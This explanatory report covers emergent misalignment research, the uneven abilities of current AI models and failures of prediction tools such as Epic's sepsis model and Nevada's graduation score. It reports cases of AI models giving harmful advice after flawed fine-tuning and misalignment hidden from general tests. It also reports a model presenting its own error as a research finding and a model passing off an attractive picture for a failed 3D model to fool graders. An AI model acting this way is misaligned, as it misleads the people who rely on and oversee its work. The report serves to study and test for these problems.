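Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security holes made it give harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists some of these answers: the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated eradicating humans.

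Betley's group also ran a control experiment, described in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). They trained a model on the same insecure code but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone could not explain the effect. Giving someone unsafe code without a warning implies carelessness or malice, whereas giving it to a security class does not, and the model seems to have learned from that difference.

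Most of the fine-tuned model's answers were still acceptable. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers selected afterwards, and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. At the 6% rate, a manager who read 20 answers would have about a 29% chance of seeing no misaligned ones.

Later researchers produced the effect with bad advice instead of code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates on unrelated questions of 26.8% after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after bad financial advice and 27.3% after bad sports advice. The advice was deliberately bad, so these rates don't predict what would happen if an ordinary office trained a model on files containing a few mistakes.

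### Competing explanations

One explanation is that the model already contains a representation of reckless or malicious speakers, and that training on bad examples strengthens it. Nadaf tested this on a 14-billion-parameter model. The model read the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Nadaf derived a small set of "persona" directions from the difference in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading. These directions were found before any harmful fine-tuning.

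Removing the directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random set of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding them to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is strong evidence that the directions affect how often that model gives misaligned answers, because the rate changed when Nadaf changed them.

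The method isn't yet a usable remedy, because the model also stopped showing the behaviour that the training was meant to teach. Removing the directions after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Nadaf's tests also failed to reproduce Betley's contrast in the model's answers. Training on insecure code produced misalignment rates of 1.8% to 5.2%, while training on the same code framed as teaching material produced rates of 4.5% to 8.0%. A difference in the expected direction appeared only in measurements of the first training step.

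Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the fine-tuned model switches to an evil persona. They measured how close each test question was to the training data in the original model's activations. The closer the question, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation between distance and harm of −0.73. Models prompted, rather than fine-tuned, to act as an evil persona showed no such pattern. Rewriting the training data from advice into code, or from code into advice, without changing its content reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

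The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 questions and the best-performing layer of each model. Still, a simple persona account has trouble explaining it. The same paper also found that removing a "misalignment direction" identified in a model trained on insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice behave worse, which is hard to explain on that account too. The two accounts can be partly reconciled if a shared persona makes broad misalignment possible while the training data determine which questions bring it out.

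Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested whether the effects of flawed training data depend more on the task or the subject. They made 12 sets of training data, one for each combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising). After training on flawed examples from one set, a model was usually most misaligned when it performed the same task, and changing the subject made less difference. If a model had been trained on flawed summaries of benefit claims, this would be a reason to check its summaries of medical letters before its other work on benefits.

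Another explanation is that developers train models for too long. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They saved copies of each open model during training and looked for the last copy with no statistically detectable misalignment. In the seven training runs that produced misalignment, that copy had learned an average of 93% of the task, which was writing insecure code. They couldn't obtain intermediate copies of GPT-4o, but training it in much smaller steps removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

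Early stopping worked much less well for models trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, and none could retain 90% of its task performance while avoiding misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to the overlap between bad medical advice and the test questions about harm and safety. Fine-tuning a model to advise tenants is probably closer to the medical case than to the coding one.

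Changing the training schedule does not seem to avoid the problem either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment mostly grew as a model fitted its training data more closely. They tried several schedules for varying the size of the training steps on risky financial advice, and none produced clearly better behaviour for the same closeness of fit. A developer can stop training earlier, but the model may then have learned less.

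Askin and colleagues found that retraining on good examples from almost any subject and task brought the average rate of misalignment close to zero. But *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which later training on harmless data hid the misalignment from general tests and left it intact on prompts resembling the original training data. A low misalignment score after retraining is therefore weak evidence that the problem is gone, unless the tests include such prompts.

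### What a single misalignment score can miss

Research groups have used different models, questions and scoring rules, which makes their explanations hard to compare. Domingues and colleagues addressed this with a benchmark of 3,202 test items that measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and dangerous advice. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 flawed datasets and excluded test items from the same field as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misalignment, so the flawed answers caused the changes, not fine-tuning in general.

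The benchmark measures each change as a share of the room a model had left to get worse:

change = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived in 60% of cases before training and 72% afterwards, the change is 0.30, because the rate rose by 12 percentage points out of a possible 40. The average change across behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.565 for the most susceptible model to 0.001 for the least. The low figure may be due to the fine-tuning method, which left much of that model's unusual internal structure unchanged.

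Scores on the usual test, the eight questions from Betley's group, tracked the overall size of these changes fairly well but often did not show what had changed. Models trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions despite a change of 0.18 in discrimination on the new benchmark. Models trained on one set of wrong maths answers also scored zero, despite a change of 0.31 in deception. A rise in discrimination would matter a great deal to a benefit office, but a clean result on the usual test would not reveal it. The figures for individual models are less certain than the general pattern, because Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, and Schreiber and Goldstein found that results can differ between two runs of the same training.

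### Training data that looks harmless

A sensible office would not fine-tune a model on malicious advice, but many offices have wrong answers in their files. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained a model with 27 billion parameters on wrong but harmless answers in maths, trivia, cooking and sport. When the training answers were in maths, misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong. The mildest errors had little effect, which is reassuring for an office with a few minor mistakes in its records.

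They then studied changes to single facts by training the model to state a false version of each of 12 recent events. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to check whether the true version still ranked higher internally. The further the true version ranked above the false one, the more misaligned the model became, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions. Presenting the same falsehood as part of a coherent story caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

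Benefit rules change every year, so an office's supplier will often have to train a model to contradict something it learned earlier. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues argue that a true update of this kind looks the same to the model as a false fact. That is plausible, but they tested false facts, not true updates that the model had not yet learned. Their result on filters is better supported. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, and a language model judging harm flagged at most 1.2%. Both flagged at least 76% of openly harmful medical and financial data. Screening the office's files for harmful content would therefore not show that they were safe to train on.

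A model can also become misaligned through training on data that a misaligned model wrote. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model wrote sequences of numbers and researchers removed those with sinister associations, such as 666. Another model trained on the rest could still become misaligned. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment could pass between models even when the student wrote all the text and the misaligned teacher only scored it. The teacher and student in their experiments came from the same original model. A buyer should therefore ask which model a supplier used to write or score the training examples, as well as what the examples contain.

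### What to test outside the specialist's field

The most useful comparison for the benefit office is between the model's answers to the same questions before and after fine-tuning. If the supplier can afford it, a third model trained on the same prompts with carefully checked answers would show whether flaws in the office's examples caused any change. Each model needs to answer each question many times, because a harmful answer that appears 6% of the time is easy to miss.

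To check for lost skills, the office should retest the model on every other job clerks use it for, in the software they use. A model fine-tuned on claims might get worse at adding up arrears or start producing letters that the system can't read. The office still needs these checks even if the model does better on maths or coding tests.

The first tests of conduct should keep the task the same and change the subject. If the model was trained on summaries of claims, the office could ask it to summarise complaints and medical letters, and check for omissions that favour one side. It should then ask open questions on unrelated matters, such as debt or a quarrel with a neighbour, because these leave more room for harmful advice. Some questions should copy the layout and wording of the training data. Deception, discrimination and dangerous advice need separate scores, since a serious change in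 one might not show in an average.

The supplier should keep copies of the model from several points in training. If the final version fails, the office can test an earlier one on the same questions, and it may pass while keeping most of the skill. The office should also repeat the tests after each update to the benefit rules, even if nothing in the new training data looks harmful.

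## How even are the abilities of today's general-purpose models?

An office that fine-tunes a model knows which field to test first, but staff using an unmodified general-purpose model have to guess where it is strong. They tend to judge by how hard a task would be for a person, and a 2023 experiment with management consultants showed that such guesses can be badly wrong. The researchers described a "jagged frontier", an uneven boundary between tasks AI does well and tasks that seem similarly difficult but that it does badly. Much stronger models have since moved the boundary a long way, but in late 2026 it is still uneven.

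### The consultants' experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, published in Organization Science in 2026, reports a randomised experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some with GPT-4 (OpenAI's best model at the time), and some with GPT-4 and a short guide to writing prompts. Of the consultants, 385 developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 tasks, such as dividing up the market and drafting a press release. The other 373 used a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands could grow most.

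| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: average quality (scale of 1 to 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe: share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brands: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brands: score for coherence | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Brands: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

On the shoe project, GPT-4 improved the consultants' work and made them about 25% faster. On the brand task, it made them faster but more often wrong. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed what its figures meant, and a consultant who simply pasted everything into GPT-4 was likely to get the wrong brand. The AI users' advice still scored higher for coherence, so a manager who judged the reports by how well they read would have preferred those from the less accurate groups.

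The abstract says AI users were "19% less likely" to reach the right answer, meaning 19 percentage points. The two AI groups were right about 65% of the time on average, compared with about 84% for the group without AI, a relative drop of about 23%.

Consultants given the prompting guide did best on the shoe task and worst on the brand task. With about 120 people in each group, chance could explain the difference between 60% and 70.6% on the brand task, but there is no sign that the guide helped anyone see where GPT-4 would fail.

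Before the experiment, the researchers adjusted the brand task until GPT-4 struggled with it. The experiment therefore shows that such tasks exist and that skilled people can fail to recognise them, but not how often they come up in a consultant's work. OpenAI has also replaced GPT-4 since then, so the results don't show which tasks today's models get wrong. Tasks with the same structure can still arise in a benefit office, where a table of earnings can look complete until someone reads in a caseworker's note that the employer paid two months' wages at once.

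### What the best models can do now

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, but he said Claude was well ahead near the end.

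METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress on less exceptional work. Its time horizon is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reports that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold per year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

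A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, and METR's tasks are largely software, so the figure does not mean that an office can leave the model alone for 27 hours. Models do very well within software, usually matching or beating the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

### Diagnosing patients and running a clinic

AI has also done very well in medicine, which is closer to institutional work. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, published in Science, in which the company's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians diagnosed simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

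This is better evidence than an exam score, because the system had to decide what to find out next as well as interpret what it was given. It is a good reason to let doctors consult such a system about a puzzling patient, and perhaps to expect them to. The typical emergency cases matter most to that argument, since journals choose their hard cases for being unusual.

A clinic does much that the study did not score. Each simulated case has a correct diagnosis on file and ends when someone names it. In a clinic, someone has to decide which patient to see first, whether a frail patient should have a painful test that would probably change nothing, and what to do when a patient refuses treatment. Many patients have nothing seriously wrong with them, so a system excellent at identifying rare diseases could still send too many healthy people for tests, for the same reason that a fraud flag's precision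 falls when fraud is rare. The clinic also has to manage a budget and answer complaints. The study did not test MAI-DxO on these tasks, so it provides no evidence that the system would do them badly. Experiments in which agents run shops are closer to this kind of work.

### Tests on ordinary professional work

Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research project design. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

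Epoch scored the results against a rubric, a list of what it would expect from an employee's work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place in October. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that both models met 65% of the rubric on average, and that only a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over.

That does not put the models 65% of the way to doing the job, because they may have met the easier items, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that involved judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the length of other models' output, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models'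 abilities. The same model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met the employee standard, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch's index of general capability. Yet Fable 5.2 had, before its release, put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

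The Remote Labor Index is broader than the small sample of eleven tasks from one research organisation. It covers 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reported a rate of 2.5% for the best agent in October 2025. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%, based on only 218 of the projects. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since then, so the rate is probably higher now.

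The index counts a project that is nearly good enough as a failure, and many of its projects require professional design software, which agents still operate poorly. A low automation rate is therefore weak evidence about how well they handle letters and spreadsheets. The index is better evidence about which tasks are difficult for models. Models did not do worse on projects that had taken people longer, so the Center for AI Safety concluded that time horizons do not suit this range of work. The models could not transcribe music, which a professional does quickly, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. An office that gives a model all its five-minute jobs because it assumes short jobs are safe is repeating the consultants' mistake.

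OpenAI found a similar spread inside its own research teams. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), it estimated that its agents completed 46% of their assigned research tasks unaided in October, compared with 23% in March, counting tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Even for agents working for the company that built them, in the field it knows best, the average would be a badly misleading guide to either kind of task.

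### Whether a model gets the same thing right twice

A model's abilities can also be uneven within one kind of task. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of a question. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the upper limit of a model's ability and hide the lower limit.

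A test of spreadsheet analysis gave a similar result for office work. OpenAI's newest model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Two different kinds of model could get that score. One would have a 91% chance of being right on every question at every attempt, since 0.91 to the fifth power is about 0.62. The other would always be right on 62.5% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. An office could catch many of the first model's mistakes by running each question several times and looking for disagreement, but this wouldn't catch the second model's mistakes, because that model would repeat them.

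The difference matters to an institution that is supposed to treat similar cases the same way. If a small change in wording alters the answer, two tenants with the same income and rent could get different decisions because one wrote "my partner" and the other "my husband".

Errors can also build up over a long piece of work. Futurism's *Microsoft AI Researchers Just Discovered Something* describes an experiment in which leading models corrupted an average of 25% of document content during complex assignments. Developers have since replaced those models, so the percentage is out of date. But an office that lets a model edit case files should still compare the whole file before and after, because checking only the paragraph the model was asked to change would miss damage elsewhere.

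### Is the unevenness a passing stage?

Models may be improving at everything, with their weak spots just being tasks they cannot do well yet. A good deal of evidence supports this reading. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in about eight months, and OpenAI's success rate on research tasks doubled in seven months. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on its first attempt, and Epoch has partly automated its chart-making.

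The weaknesses have also become subtler. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the consultants' experiment, writes in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that they are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to rebuild a famously hard 1941 literature course as something enjoyable. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but found none of them on its own. It also wrote an economics paper that Mollick thought close to a real contribution. The paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything.

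The unevenness could pass in two ways. The gap between a model's best and worst abilities might close, or the worst might become good enough for the job while the best pull further ahead. The second would be enough for most offices. It wouldn't matter to the benefit office that its model was better at number theory than at writing letters if the letters were good. So far, the figures show both weak and strong areas improving, but they don't show the gap closing.

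The kind of task that models struggle with has not changed much either. In October 2025, Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* described GDPval, an OpenAI test on tasks from 44 occupations. Models did well when they were given the brief and all the data. They seemed to do less well in occupations that depended on working out what a client really wanted, or on judgement calls that went beyond the data. Epoch described nearly the same difference a year and several generations of models later.

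### Or does it follow from how developers train models?

The other reading is that models are best at what developers can check. A program can reliably reward a correct proof or working code, but not a good research plan or a wise decision about whom to help first. If this is right, models will remain weak in judgement until developers can reward it well, however large the models become.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Mowshowitz also finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. That is an impression, but the Center for AI Safety has measured how far an AI grader can overrate work. It built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and set its threshold to match human verdicts on older models.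 The judge then passed 17.9% of the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the judge passed 18.8% and human evaluators accepted 8.33%.

One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. The client wanted a floor plan and a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model of the room, so it used an image generator to make an attractive picture instead. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and check the geometry, and AI judges are bad at using 3D software. The Center for AI Safety used its judge only to score finished work, but if a developer used a similar judge to supply rewards, training would favour the attractive picture over an honest attempt to model the room.

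Models still do badly on some tasks that are easy to check, which counts against this reading. The questions in *Humanity's First Exam* have definite answers, yet visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. Code for serving models can be run and timed, but it was among the work OpenAI's agents failed most often. Video game wins are also easy to check, and Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of its runs of the strategy game Slay the Spire at the base difficulty but 17% at the hardest, where the best human players win an estimated 85%.

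Some apparent failures of judgement may also come from missing information. An Epoch designer who makes a clean, simple chart has probably had many earlier charts sent back, whereas the models got some examples and one attempt. Mollick could not always tell whether a disappointing result came from a weakness in the model, a difference in taste or a failure to say what he wanted. If missing information is the cause, an office could fix part of the problem by writing down what its experienced staff know, without waiting for a better model.

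The evidence fits a mixture of the two explanations better than either alone. Training on checkable answers probably explains much of the lead in mathematics and software, but poor perception and clumsy use of ordinary programs account for many of the failures elsewhere. Those two weaknesses seem more likely to be temporary, because developers can check whether a model has read a diagram correctly or clicked the right button. The weakness in judgement more plausibly results from training.

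### What evidence would settle it

The most direct test would give the same set of tasks to several generations of models. Half the tasks would have checkable answers and half would depend on judgement, with both halves taking a skilled person equally long and supplying the same amount of background. If the gap in performance between the halves shrank with each generation, the unevenness would look temporary. If performance on both halves improved but the gap stayed, training would be the more likely cause of the unevenness.

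Existing benchmarks are poorly suited to measuring how even models' abilities are, because their designers favour tasks that models fail. Epoch removes a task once models can do it, and Kelly and colleagues started from questions that a model had missed. Both are sensible ways to find current weaknesses, but a test built this way will find some at any date, even if weaknesses are becoming rare.

A training experiment would be more informative still. Researchers could take one task that depends on judgement, such as choosing which of several research plans to fund, and pay experts for reliable verdicts on thousands of examples. They would then train a model on those verdicts and have people, not an AI judge, grade it on that task and similar ones. If the model improved greatly on the trained task alone, that would mean a good reward had been missing, and that developers would have to supply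 one for each kind of judgement. If it improved on the other tasks as well, training on a few tasks might be enough to improve judgement on many. The small models that Yin and colleagues trained on chat did improve well beyond chat, but a judge model scored their open-ended answers.

METR reports that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, which somewhat supports the first reading. This evidence would be stronger if outsiders knew what the developers had trained those models on, because a company that had quietly paid for thousands of expert verdicts would get the same result.

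The benefit office does not have to wait for an answer, because it has to test each task separately on either reading, but the answer does affect how it should plan. It can keep a file of the letters and spreadsheets its current model gets wrong and try them again on every new release, since work of that sort has been improving within months. It has less reason to expect the same progress in ordering the queue, where nobody can supply the right answers to train on. It should also retest the jobs its model already does well, because a newer model can do worse. The Decoder notes that Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.25% on the Remote Labor Index, behind much older systems.

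## What happened when prediction tools were used beyond what they had been tested for?

The benefit office's manager wants to give new jobs to a tool that does its current one well. Hospitals, schools, companies and governments have made similar moves, and researchers, journalists and official inquiries have recorded some of the results. Some tools worked well at their original job but failed at one nobody had tested them for, while others had never worked well at their original job. An institution needs to know which problem it has, because limiting what the tool is used for can fix only the first.

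Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that critics of AI often overlook tools that don't work. Audits of hiring software, for example, mostly check whether it selects enough people from protected groups, and rarely whether it can pick good employees. Another of their examples is a formula that Idaho built to limit how much help people with developmental disabilities could receive. The formula did this badly, even though Idaho was using it for its intended purpose. The state had thrown out two-thirds of its historical records because of errors before it worked out the formula.

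Raji and colleagues' categories also include misuse. In one year, Las Vegas police used unsuitable pictures for almost half of their facial recognition searches, which would have made even a good system unreliable. Some tools are both flawed and misused, and the best-studied example is a hospital alert.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to hospitals, released a model to warn staff when a patient was developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

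Three years later, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They measured an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who doesn't, so guessing would get 0.5. At the usual alert threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct, according to Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*.

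Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the dispute was over how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objected to its defining sepsis by billing codes, which are an imprecise guide to when a patient became ill. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. AI as Normal Technology's *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* points out that a doctor who has ordered antibiotics has usually spotted the problem already, yet Epic's evaluation counted these cases as successes. Epic had therefore tested an easier task than the one hospitals wanted the model to do, which was to warn doctors before they spotted sepsis themselves.

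Ostermayer and colleagues measured when the warnings came in two county emergency departments in Houston, using 145,885 visits from 2023. The model gave an alert in the six hours before sepsis in only 14.7% of cases. The alert came after sepsis had begun in half of the 2,253 visits that had both. The model did much better than simulated random alerts, which caught 1.3% of cases, but a useful alert has to improve on what doctors notice without it.

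Epic released a revised model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems. All four had adjusted it first. The researchers set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

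| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the alert had to go off | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The original model's AUC on the same visits ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the revised model had a higher AUC at every site. But a score of 30 meant something different at each site. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed more than the 40% of cases it already missed. Staff would also have had to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

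A model's measured performance also depends on whether researchers score it once per hospitalisation or once per prediction. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the revised model, without local adjustment, on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts hospitals near Boston. Staff did not see the scores. When the researchers counted one result per hospitalisation, as most studies do, the AUC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every true one. When they judged each prediction by what happened in the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

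The usual method makes the model look better partly because patients without sepsis go home sooner. Their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so the model had less time to raise a false alarm about them. The usual method also ignores false alarms raised days before a patient develops sepsis. Nurses receive all these alerts, so counting each prediction is closer to what a ward would experience. Many hospitals mute an alert for some hours after it goes off. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because the muting that followed early false alarms blocked later correct ones.

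The four health systems did better on individual predictions, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours. Local adjustment may explain part of the difference, although the two groups calculated their figures differently. Either way, a hospital can't rely on another hospital's result.

AI as Normal Technology reports that Epic stopped selling its one-size-fits-all model a year after the 2021 study. By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using that model in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised version.

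### Nevada's graduation score

Infinite Campus, a company that sells student-record software, built a tool to warn schools about students who might not graduate on time. It combines about 75 facts, such as grades, absences and how often a parent logs in to the school's website, into a "grad score" between 50 and 150. Schools in several states use low scores to identify students who need attention. *A State Uses AI to Determine School Funding* (Lieberman, 2024) reports that the company showed Nevada figures putting the tool's accuracy at about 95%. Roughly 19% of Nevada's students don't graduate on time, so a tool that predicted on-time graduation for every student would be right about 81% of the time. The score still seems useful for its original purpose, though the company says it is less reliable for younger children and for recent arrivals from other states.

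Nevada also used the score to decide which students qualified for extra funding. A 2023 law, described by The Nevada Independent, directed this "at-risk" funding to the fifth of students most in need of help to graduate. According to *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025), each eligible student brings in 35% of the state's base amount, which was $9,414 in the 2025 fiscal year. A student just under the cut-off therefore brought in about $3,295, while one just over it brought in nothing. Students with disabilities and students learning English receive separate funding and are not counted for the at-risk money.

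The state had previously counted every student eligible for free or cheaper school meals. According to the Nevada Department of Education, the number of funded students fell from 271,618 to 63,049, while the money rose from $67 million to $198 million. Some schools lost almost all of their share. Mater Academy, a group of three charter schools with many poor students, went from about 1,700 eligible students to 45. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Nevada asked AI which students need help. The answer caused an outcry*, a reprint of a New York Times article, describes a school with more than 250 low-income children, about a dozen of them homeless, where no student qualified.

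The same article attributes the lower total to the AI system, which it says calculated that the old estimate was far too high. But the law fixed the share at a fifth, so any ranking of students would have produced a similar drop. The score determined which students were in that fifth. Charlie Kratsch, the founder of Infinite Campus, told Lieberman that the company was not qualified to recommend where a state should draw the line for funding. Nevada drew it at the 20th percentile, where the company's "medium risk" band ends.

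A prediction that a student will graduate also doesn't show whether the student needs extra funding. Mater's schools offer tutoring after class and send food home with pupils on Fridays. If that help works, the pupils look likely to graduate, and the school loses the funding that paid for it. To avoid this, the score would have to estimate what would happen without the help, which Infinite Campus didn't build it to do. David Knight, who studies education finance, told Lieberman that there was "zero research" on how much more it costs to educate a child with a score of 72 than one with a different score.

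An early-warning score should change quickly when a student's circumstances do, but a school budget needs to stay fairly steady. Tanner and colleagues found that 47% of the students who were eligible in 2022/23 had lost their eligibility a year later. This comprised 27% whose scores had changed, 17% who had left the state's public schools and 3% who had moved into another funding category. If Nevada had based eligibility on enrolment in public assistance programmes instead, 28% would have lost it. Newly eligible students offset much of the loss across the state, but not in every district. Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, had a net loss of 49 eligible students out of 53,670, whereas Washoe County's count fell by 36%.

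Tanner and colleagues also found evidence in the score's favour. Among at-risk students, 60% were at the lowest level in English, compared with 26% of other students. This is weaker support than it seems, because school performance is one of the score's inputs. The evaluation assumed, without testing, that the score predicted graduation accurately.

Infinite Campus removed race, gender and birth country from the model after the outcry. A state commission voted in March 2024 to drop the fixed fifth. In May 2026, the Nevada Commission on School Funding's *Bill Draft Request* (2026) still listed the change only as a possible bill. Educate Nevada Now, a group that campaigns for more school funding, puts Clark County's loss in the latest school year at $36 million in *HOPE FOR SYSTEMIC SUPPORT FOR AT-RISK STUDENTS REDUCED TO TRIAGE*.

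### Zillow's price estimates

Zillow, a US property website, publishes estimates of what homes are worth today. In 2018 it began buying houses to renovate and resell within months, and in February 2021 it started using its published estimate as the opening cash offer for some of them. According to the company's figures that year, half of its estimates for homes not on the market were within 6.9% of the eventual sale price. That is accurate enough to help a curious owner, but 6.9% of a $300,000 house is about $21,000, which could easily exceed a reseller's profit.

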